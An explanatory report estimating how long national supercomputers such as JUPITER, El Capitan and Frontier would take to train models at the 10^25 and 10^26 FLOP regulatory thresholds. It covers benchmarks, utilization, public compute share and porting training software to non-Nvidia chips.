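# National supercomputers and state AI platforms as capacity for training frontier AI models

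## What would let a public supercomputer train a frontier model?

A national supercomputer is a very large computer that a government or public body pays for and shares among researchers, mostly for scientific simulation. Examples include Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, JUPITER at the Jülich research center in western Germany, and LineShine in Shenzhen, which still led the TOP500 (2026) world ranking in November. These machines also train AI models, because much of the hardware that speeds up a climate simulation can also speed up the training of a language model. But companies train the frontier models, meaning those near the most capable of their time. Whether a public machine could train one depends partly on its speed and the time available, and partly on practical conditions.

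### Simulation machines and AI clusters

National supercomputers traditionally solve the equations of physics on very fine grids. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) says the uses of LineShine include a global simulation of air, ocean, land and ice at one-kilometer resolution, earthquake modeling, turbulence studies, and a search through ten trillion candidate drug compounds. Several of these already combine simulation with AI.

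Like a national supercomputer, a company's AI cluster has thousands of processors on a fast network, but its chips favor a different kind of arithmetic, and its owner can give most of it to one job for months. That job is usually pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from one AI datacenter where pretraining made up 3.2% of the jobs and used 94% of the processor time.

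Public centers divide their machines more evenly. The study *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), which trained models on images of human brain tissue, used 64 to 256 of JUPITER's 23,536 chips for each pretraining run, or at most about one percent of the machine.

Public computing also tends to separate roles that a large company can combine. The owner holds title to the hardware, the host provides the site, the operator runs the system and schedules the work, and the users receive machine time to run their own programs. The Italian center CINECA hosts Leonardo, but the machine belongs to EuroHPC, the joint body of the EU, member states and private partners that buys Europe's shared supercomputers. JUPITER is a EuroHPC machine at Forschungszentrum Jülich, whose supercomputing center operates it. Raffi and colleagues were JUPITER users who received time through an early-access program.

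The organization that hosts a public supercomputer can also help develop a model trained on it. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (Kieckhefen, Gutiérrez Hermosillo Muriedas and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather model trained on JUPITER and on Finland's LUMI. The team included staff from the centers that host the two machines and an employee of the chipmaker Nvidia. This overlap matters for AI law, which mostly places duties on whoever develops a model. On a public machine, the developer is often a user who owns none of the hardware, but it may also be the host.

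### Speed, precision and the TOP500

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on non-integer numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine. One exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s.

A supercomputer's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Shorter numbers need less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them each second. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) explain in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that simulations in physics, chemistry and biology need 64-bit accuracy for most of their data, while machine learning can use 32 bits and increasingly fewer. AI training today mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

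Peak speed is the speed the chips would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Utilization is the share of that peak a program achieves, and it varies widely with the task. LineShine reached about 80% of its 64-bit peak on a test that suits it well, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On HPCG, a test closer to the data-heavy patterns of real applications, it reached less than 1%.

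The TOP500 ranking is based on HPL, a test that times the solution of an enormous system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. HPL is a reasonable measure for simulation but a poor one for AI training, which uses 16-bit arithmetic, because the ratio between 64-bit and 16-bit speed differs so much from chip to chip. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists LineShine at 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL and JUPITER at 1.000. But JUPITER's theoretical 16-bit peak is 23.3 exaflop/s, more than twice the roughly 11 exaflop/s that Dongarra reports for LineShine.

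The list is also incomplete because entry is voluntary. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) named the clusters of China's national laboratories and of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among those not entered.

A companion test, HPL-MxP, is closer to AI work. It does most of the calculation in low precision, usually 16-bit, then corrects the rough answer step by step until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. The score is the number of operations that ordinary HPL would count for the problem, divided by the total time. Dongarra and Luszczek therefore caution that it is not a traditional FLOP/s figure. *HPL MxP*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's supercomputing site, describes the test as little more than a measurement of how fast the chips multiply matrices at whatever precision the entrant picks, because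 the low-precision phase takes nearly all the time on a large problem. Entrants who used 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubled their scores, until the rules set a minimum of 16 bits.

This bias is almost an advantage for estimating training speed, since training also consists largely of low-precision matrix multiplication. But the test does not remove the distortion. LineShine and JUPITER both score 7.92 exaflop/s, which is 72% of the 16-bit peak for LineShine and 34% for JUPITER. The test also does not read training data steadily, as a real run must. It is better to start with a machine's 16-bit peak and multiply it by a utilization measured in actual training.

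### From model size to days on a machine

Two formulas connect a model to a machine. The European Commission (2025) sets out both in an annex to its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models. The one for the size of a run is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from, counting repeats). The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which costs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backward through the same parameters to find out how each should change, which costs about twice as much. Two operations plus four make six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens thus needs about 10^25 FLOP.

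In a mixture-of-experts model, P is the number of active parameters. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. The unused experts take up memory but require no arithmetic. A trillion-parameter model that activates 100 billion parameters per token therefore takes about as much compute to train as an ordinary model with 100 billion parameters.

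The other formula gives the time:

time = C ÷ (peak speed × utilization)

Peak speed here means the number of chips multiplied by the peak of each.

Interrante-Grant, Varela-Rosa and colleagues (2025) complain in *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* that companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so there is no agreed figure for how much compute a frontier run takes. Two compute thresholds from legislation, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, serve as markers instead. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties on a developer, such as notifying a regulator. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, from the planned model and data or from the planned chips and hours, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until it exists.

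Compute is only a rough proxy for those abilities, and the total depends on the counting rules. The Commission's rules treat every operation the same, whatever its precision, and allow an estimate to be off by 30%. For the largest models, the total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, but not failed experiments.

Raffi and colleagues put JUPITER's peak in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, at 23.3 exaflop/s. At 35% utilization, the whole machine performs about 8.2 × 10^18 useful operations per second (23.3 × 10^18 × 0.35). At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 1.23 million seconds, or about 14 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 142 days.

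A small-scale measurement supports the 35%. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) reports 370 teraflop/s (trillion operations per second) per chip for a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on JUPITER, or 37% of the chip's peak of roughly 990. The run used 128 chips, about half a percent of the machine.

The evidence is less encouraging near full scale. Kieckhefen and colleagues reached 3.96 exaflop/s on 20,480 chips, about 20% of the 16-bit peak. The comparison is not quite fair to JUPITER, because they were training a weather model with an unusual design, and parts of the calculation ran in slower 32-bit formats. But the figure covers only the training steps, and the team had adapted this version of the model to suit the hardware. The version meant to forecast well, which they trained on 1,536 chips, sustained less than 5% of peak. A figure of 35% for the whole machine therefore looks optimistic,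 at least for a first attempt.

Here is how the JUPITER estimate moves with utilization and with the share of the machine that one user gets.

| Share of JUPITER | Utilization | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | 50% | 10 days | 99 days |
| Whole machine | 35% | 14 days | 142 days |
| Whole machine | 20% | 25 days | 248 days |
| One quarter | 35% | 57 days | 568 days |
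| One tenth | 35% | 142 days | 3.9 years |
| 256 chips | 35% | 3.6 years | 36 years |

The top row uses the 50% that the Commission assumes in its worked examples. Moving to 8-bit arithmetic could cut any of these times by up to half, provided that the model still learns properly and utilization does not fall. Unavailable hardware lengthens them. JUPITER was still in the last phase of its build-up when Kieckhefen and colleagues used it, and they had access to about 5,200 of its 5,884 nodes (each with four chips). That alone would lengthen the 14 days to 16.

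The share matters more than anything else in the table, and centers usually grant it as a budget of hours. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that training the French language model Lucie 7B took about three months and 574,564 GPU-hours on the newest part of the Jean Zay supercomputer, roughly 5% of what that part provides in a year. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI training.) At 35% utilization, 5% of JUPITER's annual capacity would provide about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and 10^26 FLOP would take almost 40% of it.

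Lucie's training took far less compute than its GPU hours would have supplied at that utilization. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP, around 5% of what the GPUs could have done in those hours at their 16-bit peak. Some of the gap may come from tests and restarts, which also count against an allocation.

### What the formulas leave out

Utilization depends heavily on the interconnect, the network between the chips. No single chip can hold a large model, so each works on part of the model or the data and exchanges results with the others at every step. Raffi and colleagues found that this exchange takes little time inside a node but 30% to over 70% of the runtime once a job spreads across a supercomputer. The share varied widely with the method of dividing the work, and one method stayed below 10%. Their benchmark performs the real communication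 but replaces the calculation with timed pauses, so these figures are estimates for a full training run.

In the same tests on JUPITER, jobs that imitated the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 224 chips also lost about 15% of their speed when other users' jobs shared the network. The loss fell to 5% when the nodes sat in groups of four on the same switch. A company that runs one job on its own cluster has much less of this slowdown.

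Storage can also leave expensive chips idle. Interrante-Grant and colleagues, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, found that their GPUs worked in short bursts and sat idle while data loaded. They fixed this by shrinking a 2-terabyte dataset to 25 gigabytes before training, copying it to every node and loading it in parallel. Their model had at most 350 million parameters, and they note that a larger one would have required splitting the model across chips and further tuning. On JUPITER, Kieckhefen and colleagues had to stagger file reads, with 128 processes reading at a time, to avoid overloading the shared file system.

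Training a frontier model also takes uninterrupted time. A 142-day run on all of JUPITER would shut out every other user, and a public center would have to justify that to the scientists waiting in its queue. Raffi and colleagues needed a special reservation to use 2,400 of the chips at once, even for short tests. Hardware also breaks during a run that long, so the team has to save the model's state regularly and restart from the last good copy.

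All of this requires people who have done it before, and most of them work for companies that publish little about their methods. Interrante-Grant and colleagues describe researchers outside those companies solving the same scaling problems on their own. Data is also a limit. The 100-billion-parameter model in the example above would need 16.7 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, about seven times as many as the Lucie team used, counting repeated tokens.

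## How much training compute do public machines have?

The formula used for JUPITER also gives a rough upper limit on training compute for other public machines. The estimates below assume 35% utilization and a single training run that has the whole machine to itself, with no time lost to failures.

All peak speeds are for dense 16-bit arithmetic. Many recent chips have a "sparse" mode, which skips half of the multiplications when the model's numbers contain zeros in a fixed pattern. This doubles the peak speed listed on the data sheet, but ordinary training makes little use of it.

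| Machine | Owner or host | Chips | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | US Energy Department, Livermore | about 45,000 AMD MI300A | 44 | 8 | 75 |
| JUPITER | EuroHPC, Jülich | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 23.3 | 14 | 142 |
| Frontier | US Energy Department, Oak Ridge | 37,632 AMD MI250X | 14.4 | 23 | 230 |
| Aurora | US Energy Department, Argonne | 63,744 Intel GPU Max | at least 11.6 | at most 29 | at most 285 |
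| Lux | US Energy Department with AMD, Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X, at most about 5,000 (estimate) | at most about 12 | at least 28 | at least 276 |
| LineShine | National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen | 45,360 LX2 | 11 | 30 | 301 |
| Alps | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | about 10,750 Nvidia GH200 | 10.6 | 31 | 311 |
| ABCI 3.0 | AIST, a Japanese national research institute | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | 6.06 | 55 | 546 |
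| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, for the UK government | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5.39 | 61 | 613 |
| LUMI | EuroHPC, Finland | 11,912 AMD MI250X | 4.56 | 72 | 725 |
| Leonardo | EuroHPC, Italy | 13,824 Nvidia A100 | 4.31 | 77 | 767 |
| Equinox (announced for 2026) | Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | about 25 | 13 | 132 |
| Solstice (planned) | Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | about 250 | 1.3 | 13 |

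Raffi and colleagues list the peak speeds of JUPITER, Alps, LUMI and Leonardo. Their figure for LUMI implies 383 teraflop/s per chip. Frontier uses the same chip, so Dongarra's count of 9,408 nodes with four chips each gives 14.4 exaflop/s. Isambard-AI uses the same chip as JUPITER, and the H200 in ABCI has almost the same 16-bit speed. The El Capitan figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which puts the machine at 22% of Colossus, xAI's 200,000-chip cluster, which had a 16-bit peak of 200 exaflop/s in March 2025.

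The peak performance of Aurora and Lux is harder to estimate. Aurora's 11.6 exaflop/s is its score on HPL-MxP, a mixed-precision test, so its true peak must be higher. Intel's nominal rating for the chip would give about 53 exaflop/s. But Pilz and colleagues call El Capitan, at 44 exaflop/s, the largest public machine they know of, so Aurora's usable peak is probably between its test score and the nominal figure.

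Lux's 16-bit peak is no more than about 12 exaflop/s, if its TOP500 run used the whole machine and was about as efficient as El Capitan's. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, reports that Lux entered the November list at No. 14, so its 64-bit score is below Leonardo's 241 petaflop/s. AMD rates the MI355X, the chip Lux uses, about 32 times faster in dense 16-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit.

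The "AI exaflops" in announcements are usually much larger than the figures in the table. Isambard-AI's advertised 21 exaflops is its speed in sparse 8-bit arithmetic, which is four times its dense 16-bit rate. When Nvidia announced Equinox and Solstice in October 2025, it gave 2,200 exaflops for the pair, or 20 petaflop/s per chip. The chips reach that speed only in sparse 4-bit arithmetic, and it is eight times their dense 16-bit rate. Dongarra lists about 40 "exa-operations" for LineShine, but these are 8-bit integer operations.

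In theory, almost every machine here could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Even Leonardo, the slowest with a firm figure, would need only eleven weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take El Capitan two and a half months, JUPITER under five, Frontier nearly eight, and LineShine and Alps about ten each. The four smaller machines would need between a year and a half and just over two years, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

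El Capitan's lead is also the least available, because the machine's main job is simulating nuclear weapons for the US government.

The 35% figure comes from a small run on Nvidia hardware, and other chips may do worse. On a single LUMI node, Raffi and colleagues found that an ordinary training program took about 2.5 times as long as their idealized timing model predicted. That model assumes the speeds on the chip's data sheet, so the program can't have used more than about 40% of the peak, even without any traffic between nodes. Training in 8-bit floating-point numbers could speed up El Capitan, JUPITER, Alps, Isambard-AI and ABCI, but the chips in Frontier, LUMI, Leonardo and LineShine don't support that format.

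### The November 2026 TOP500

TOP500 (2026) reports that the ten leading systems did not change between June and November. These are the top five, with their scores on HPL (Linpack), the 64-bit test that decides the ranking, and on HPL-MxP.

| Rank | System | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 |
| 2 | El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 |
| 3 | Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 |
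| 4 | Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 |
| 5 | JUPITER | 1.000 | between 3.3 and 7.92 |

LineShine leads on HPL but scores less than half as much as El Capitan on HPL-MxP. TOP500's June release attributes this to LineShine's lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. The leaders on HPL-MxP were the same in November, according to a Russian trade report, Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). JUPITER's range is inferred from its places on the HPL-MxP list. The lower bound is 3.3 exaflop/s, the score of a system below it when TOP500 (2025) ranked it fourth, and the upper bound is 7.92 exaflop/s, the score with which LineShine has since overtaken it.

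El Capitan has about three times Frontier's 16-bit peak but only one and a half times Frontier's HPL-MxP score, because Frontier reached 79% of its peak on the test and El Capitan reached 38%. It is hard to know how much of that difference in efficiency would also occur when training a language model.

Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest in TOP500's history. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that the largest newcomer, HANGANG, entered at No. 12 with 342.6 petaflop/s. It is also a public machine, at South Korea's KISTI institute, and uses the same Nvidia chip as Alps. Scaling Alps's 16-bit peak by the ratio of the two machines' HPL scores gives roughly 8.4 exaflop/s for HANGANG, enough for 10^25 FLOP in about 39 days.

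*China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the low turnover to AI data centers, which are absorbing the new hardware. ServerNews describes a mature market in which the leaders keep their places. Both could be right, since the score needed to enter the list still rose by 7.3% in six months. But many of the largest new machines belong to companies that did not submit them for ranking.

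Pilz and colleagues say companies stay off the TOP500 list because running the test takes a cluster and its engineers away from training or serving models, which earns money. A company that wants publicity can instead write a blog post that is vague about the number and size of its clusters, to avoid informing competitors. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, which Pilz and colleagues tentatively attribute to a wish to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions. LineShine was entered in June 2026, but TOP500 says no other big Chinese system has followed. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 163 American systems and 18 Chinese ones, and these numbers therefore reflect disclosure as well as capacity.

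Some companies do take part. Microsoft's Eagle is No. 7, and the Italian energy company Eni has the machines at No. 6 and No. 8. But a machine's rank is a poor guide to its AI performance. Eagle's HPL score is only about a quarter higher than that of Fugaku, Japan's older flagship machine, but Pilz and colleagues put its 8-bit speed at almost seven times Fugaku's, because Fugaku has no GPUs.

### The public share of AI computing

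Because the TOP500 has gaps, Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. They searched company announcements, news reports, TOP500 entries and records of notable AI models for systems that could train large models. A system qualified if it had suitable chips and, when it began operating, was at least 1% as fast as the leading AI machine. They found about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, plus a smaller set of older ones.

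They then sorted the systems by owner. Systems owned by governments or universities counted as public, and those owned by companies counted as private. A mixed category covered joint ownership and private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. Measured by 16-bit computing speed, the public share fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while the private share rose from under 40% to about 80%.

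The leading public machines became 1.9 times faster each year, but the leading company machines became 2.7 times faster, so the gap widened by about 40% a year. Much of this difference comes from spending. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Summit, the Oak Ridge machine that led in 2019, at about $200 million in 2025 dollars, and that of Colossus, a company machine, at $7 billion.

The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It overrepresents public machines because governments publish details of their machines far more readily than companies do, so the real public share in 2025 was probably below 15%. The direction of the change in the public share is much more certain than the exact percentages.

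Regions also differ from the global figure. Pilz and colleagues counted 56 exaflop/s of 16-bit capacity in the whole European Union in March 2025. JUPITER's 23.3 exaflop/s equals more than 40% of that total, although the total also undercounts companies' capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch tracks chips rather than individual machines. It uses analysts' research, company statements and financial disclosures to estimate who bought each maker's chips, then converts everything into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same 8-bit speed.

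The remaining 29% includes Chinese companies, AI developers such as xAI, and smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave, so it is not a measure of the public share. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the owners it groups as "Other". Its data also cover only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, which leaves out Aurora's Intel chips and LineShine's LX2. As a result, there is no good estimate of the public share for late 2026. That share is lower than in early 2025 unless governments have since bought chips faster than the large cloud companies.

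A government can also use chips it doesn't own by renting them from a cloud company, and much of what cloud companies own serves outside customers. But Pilz and colleagues point out that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost too much for academic researchers.

### Distance from the largest training runs

The largest commercial sites have far more electric power than the public machines. LineShine draws about 42 megawatts when running HPL, and El Capitan draws 36 by Dongarra's figures. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing equipment at the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Colossus 2 follows at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. New Carlisle has roughly 25 times the power of LineShine, and its chips do more AI arithmetic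 per watt.

Comparing by speed is less direct. Colossus set the single-site record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would have reached about 1.3 million by November 2026. El Capitan equals about 44,000 H100-equivalents and JUPITER about 23,500. The largest public machine has fallen from 22% of the leading cluster in March 2025 to about 3% of the leading site. Some of that drop comes from comparing a cluster with a site, since the buildings at one site may not be networked together. Solstice, at about 250,000 H100-equivalents, would have held the record in the spring of 2025.

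A single training run rarely uses an entire site. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. At that ratio, one run at a site with 1.3 million H100-equivalents would use 130,000 of them. In 100 days at 35% utilization, they would perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^27 for the whole site.

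The largest current runs are probably nearer the top of that range. Epoch AI's database lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Pilz and colleagues report that training compute for leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 are around 4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 40 times the higher of the two legal markers.

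A run of that size would take about eight years on all of El Capitan and more than fifteen on all of JUPITER. A run at the low end of the range, 4 × 10^26 FLOP, would take ten months on El Capitan and about a year and a half on JUPITER. If Solstice is built at the announced size, it would take 53 days to complete the smaller run and nearly a year and a half to complete the larger one.

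## Can language models be pretrained on national machines without Nvidia chips?

None of the three US exascale supercomputers contains an Nvidia chip. El Capitan and Frontier use AMD's chips, and Aurora uses Intel's. Most software for training language models was developed on Nvidia hardware, so teams must first adapt it to these machines' chips. Several teams have done this and completed pretraining runs, though with far less than 10^25 FLOP. The largest models in studies of these machines were trained for only a few steps.

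### Dividing a model among chips

During training, a chip has to store much more than the model's parameters. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) count at least 16 bytes per parameter. Two hold the parameter in 16-bit form, two hold its gradient (the direction in which it should change), four hold a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight hold running averages of past gradients. A model with 7 billion parameters needs at least 112 gigabytes. An Aurora GPU has two "tiles" with 64 gigabytes each, and software treats each tile as a separate chip, so even this small model doesn't fit on one tile. The AMD chips in Frontier and LUMI also have two halves with 64 gigabytes each.

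*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) gives a slightly lower estimate of the memory a trillion-parameter model needs, at least 14 terabytes. That would fill 219 of Frontier's half-chips and leave no room for the calculation's intermediate results. There are four main ways to divide the work.

In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. After each step, the chips average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. A model too big for one chip can be trained with a "sharded" version, in which each chip permanently stores only a slice of the model and fetches the rest when needed.

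Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer among several chips. Each chip multiplies its own piece, and the chips combine their results after every layer. This produces so much traffic that the chips have to be close together. On Frontier, the two halves of a chip exchange data at 200 gigabytes per second, while each network link between nodes carries 25 gigabytes per second. Dash and colleagues therefore advise keeping tensor parallelism within one node, which has eight half-chips.

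Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a stage, which is a group of consecutive layers. The text moves from one stage to the next in small portions. The last chips are idle while the pipeline fills, and the first while it empties. With p stages and m portions, the idle time is about (p − 1)/m of the working time, so a long pipeline needs many portions to keep this fraction small.

Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model by placing different experts on different chips and sending each token to the chips that hold its experts. The experts used vary from token to token, so the traffic between chips is irregular. On Aurora, Vooturi and colleagues found it faster to send every token to all the chips in a group, because Intel's communication library handles regular traffic more efficiently.

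Large runs combine these methods. For a trillion-parameter model, Dash and colleagues split each layer 8 ways and the stack of layers into 64 stages, so one copy of the model occupied 512 half-chips. Each copy processed 1,600 sequences of text per step, which kept idle time to about 4%.

This arrangement would work poorly on the full machine. Frontier has room for 147 such copies, and if each one processed 1,600 sequences of 2,048 tokens, a single training step would use about 480 million tokens. Dash and colleagues knew of no open model that had used more than 16 million per step, and they warn that very large batches can stop a model from learning properly. But if the whole machine used 16 million tokens per step, each copy would get only about 53 sequences, and its 64-stage pipeline would be idle for longer than it worked. Better schedules reduce this idle time, but a run on all of Frontier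 would probably require dividing the model differently.

### Replacing Nvidia's software

Code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, does not run on other companies' chips. AMD's counterpart is ROCm, which includes HIP, a language similar enough to CUDA that a program can translate much of the code. Intel has its own tools. Chinese centers have to do similar work to use domestic chips.

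Dash and colleagues adapted Megatron-DeepSpeed, a widely used training framework that Nvidia and Microsoft had built for CUDA, to run on Frontier. They used a tool to convert the CUDA source code to HIP, compiled it for AMD's chips and connected it to the rest of the program. Some components normally compile during a run, but this failed on ROCm, so the team compiled them all in advance. They also rewrote the start-up procedure to suit Frontier's job scheduler. AMD's developers helped them get ROCm versions of several Nvidia libraries. Porting FlashAttention, which speeds up the step in which a model relates the words of a text to one another, raised training speed by up to 30%.

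Code that runs correctly on non-Nvidia chips can still be slow. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) tested their framework, AxoNN, on Frontier and two machines with Nvidia chips. On Frontier's AMD chips, one type of matrix multiplication in a 320-billion-parameter model reached only 6% of peak speed, while others reached 55%. The only difference was the order in which the chip read the numbers. AxoNN now times each multiplication in three arrangements during the first training step and keeps the fastest, which cut the computing time per step from 30.1 seconds to 13.2. The team also found training unstable with Nvidia's Megatron-LM code on Frontier and switched to another implementation.

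Intel's engineers wrote a new library, Optimus, for training models on Aurora. They replaced a standard mixture-of-experts component with their own version, which made one model train 1.71 times as fast. Much of the remaining work was on reliability. When thousands of tiles loaded the same model file at once, the file system could hang, so Optimus loads the file once and sends it over the network. A failing node sometimes keeps running but produces invalid numbers, which would spread to the whole model. Optimus checks for these numbers and, if it finds any, restarts the run with a spare node.

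### Throughput tests

A throughput test trains a large model for only a few steps to measure the speed. It can show that the model fits on the machine and that the chips stay busy, but not that the model would learn well or that the machine would keep running for months.

In their 2023 Frontier study, Dash and colleagues did not aim to train the models to completion. They reached 38.4% of peak throughput with 22 billion parameters, 36.1% with 175 billion and 32.0% with a trillion. They ran the trillion-parameter model for ten steps, or about 33 million tokens. Training it on 20 trillion tokens, their example of a full run, would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At the measured speed, that would take about 20 years on 3,072 half-chips, the most they used. All of Frontier would need about ten months if utilization stayed the same.

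Singh and colleagues tested whether it does, again in ten-step runs. They made the model larger as they added chips, from 5 billion parameters on 512 units to 320 billion on 32,768.

| Chips (half-chips on Frontier) | Frontier, AMD | Perlmutter, Nvidia A100 | Alps, Nvidia GH200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 41.1% | 50.6% | not tested |
| 1,024 | 39.3% | 61.9% | 30.6% |
| 4,096 | 37.6% | 48.5% | 27.0% |
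| 6,144 | not tested | not tested | 23.4% |
| 8,192 | 36.3% | not tested | not tested |
| 16,384 | 32.4% | not tested | not tested |
| 32,768 | 22.0% | not tested | not tested |

Frontier did worse than Perlmutter, a machine at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, but better than Alps. The network may explain the order. Each node on all three machines has four links of 25 gigabytes per second, but a node's chips can perform almost 4 petaflop/s on Alps, compared with about 1.5 on Frontier and 1.25 on Perlmutter, so Alps has the least bandwidth relative to its computing speed. Frontier's AMD chips also fall further short of their advertised peak than Perlmutter's chips do. In a simple matrix multiplication, half of a Frontier chip reached 65% of its advertised peak, while Perlmutter's chip reached 90%.

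The last row matters most for a frontier run, because even 32,768 half-chips are only 44% of Frontier. The 22% in that row probably overstates the useful work. To save memory, Singh and colleagues discarded intermediate results and recalculated them later, which adds about a third to the arithmetic, and their operation count seems to include the repeats. They project that an 80-billion-parameter model would take 25.5 days to process 2 trillion tokens on 8,192 half-chips, which by the usual formula is 28% of peak rather than 36%. Reducing the 22% by the same proportion gives about 17%. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP on all of Frontier would take about seven weeks, compared with 23 days at 35%.

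On Aurora, Vooturi and colleagues at Intel measured how speed changed as they spread a 220-billion-parameter model over more tiles. Scaling efficiency stayed around 90% from 384 tiles to 12,288, about a tenth of the machine, meaning that each tile worked about 90% as fast as it had in the smallest run. They do not publish utilization, the share of the chip's peak speed that the program used. A program with 10% utilization on 384 tiles could have the same scaling efficiency as one with 40%.

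A weather model gives a better idea of what Aurora can do. *AERIS* (2025) puts the 16-bit peak of Aurora's GPU at 458 teraflop/s, or about 29 exaflop/s for the machine, well below the 53 exaflop/s that Intel's nominal rating implies. The model sustained 10 exaflop/s on 120,960 tiles, according to *AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025), a talk by one of the leaders of Argonne's language-model training. That is about 36% of the peak for those tiles, which make up 95% of the machine. If a language model ran as fast, Aurora could complete 10^25 FLOP in about 11 days. But the weather team designed its way of dividing the work for its type of model, and a language model would need its own.

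### Completed pretraining

The models teams have trained to completion on these machines are much smaller. Oak Ridge researchers trained FORGE, a suite of open models for science, on Frontier. Singh and colleagues report that its scaling tests reached 28% of peak on up to 2,048 half-chips. For *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier*, Yin, Bose and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.7 and 6.7 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of materials-science text. They chose the models' dimensions partly to suit the AMD chip. Among designs of about a billion parameters, speed varied from 58 to 76 teraflop/s per half-chip, and the fastest reached about 40% of peak.

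In Finland, Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues (*FinGPT*, 2023) trained seven Finnish models on LUMI, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. They used up to 768 AMD chips, about 6% of the machine, and ported the same framework as the Frontier team. Text was scarcer than computing time. They had 38 billion tokens, so they trained the models on the same text about eight times over to reach 300 billion.

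Even a machine without GPUs, such as Japan's Fugaku, can train a language model. A group that included the research institute RIKEN, Fujitsu and the Tokyo Institute of Technology used 13,824 of Fugaku's nodes to train Fugaku-LLM, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 380 billion tokens, and released it in May 2024.

Other projects further trained existing models, which takes much less compute than training one from scratch. Luukkonen and colleagues added Finnish to BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. *Aurora-M* (2024), unrelated to the Aurora machine, used 128 of LUMI's chips for 48 days to train a model further on several languages and computer code. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) used 1,472 half-chips of Frontier to train Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on astronomy. A large parameter count in such a project is weak evidence that the machine could have trained the original model.

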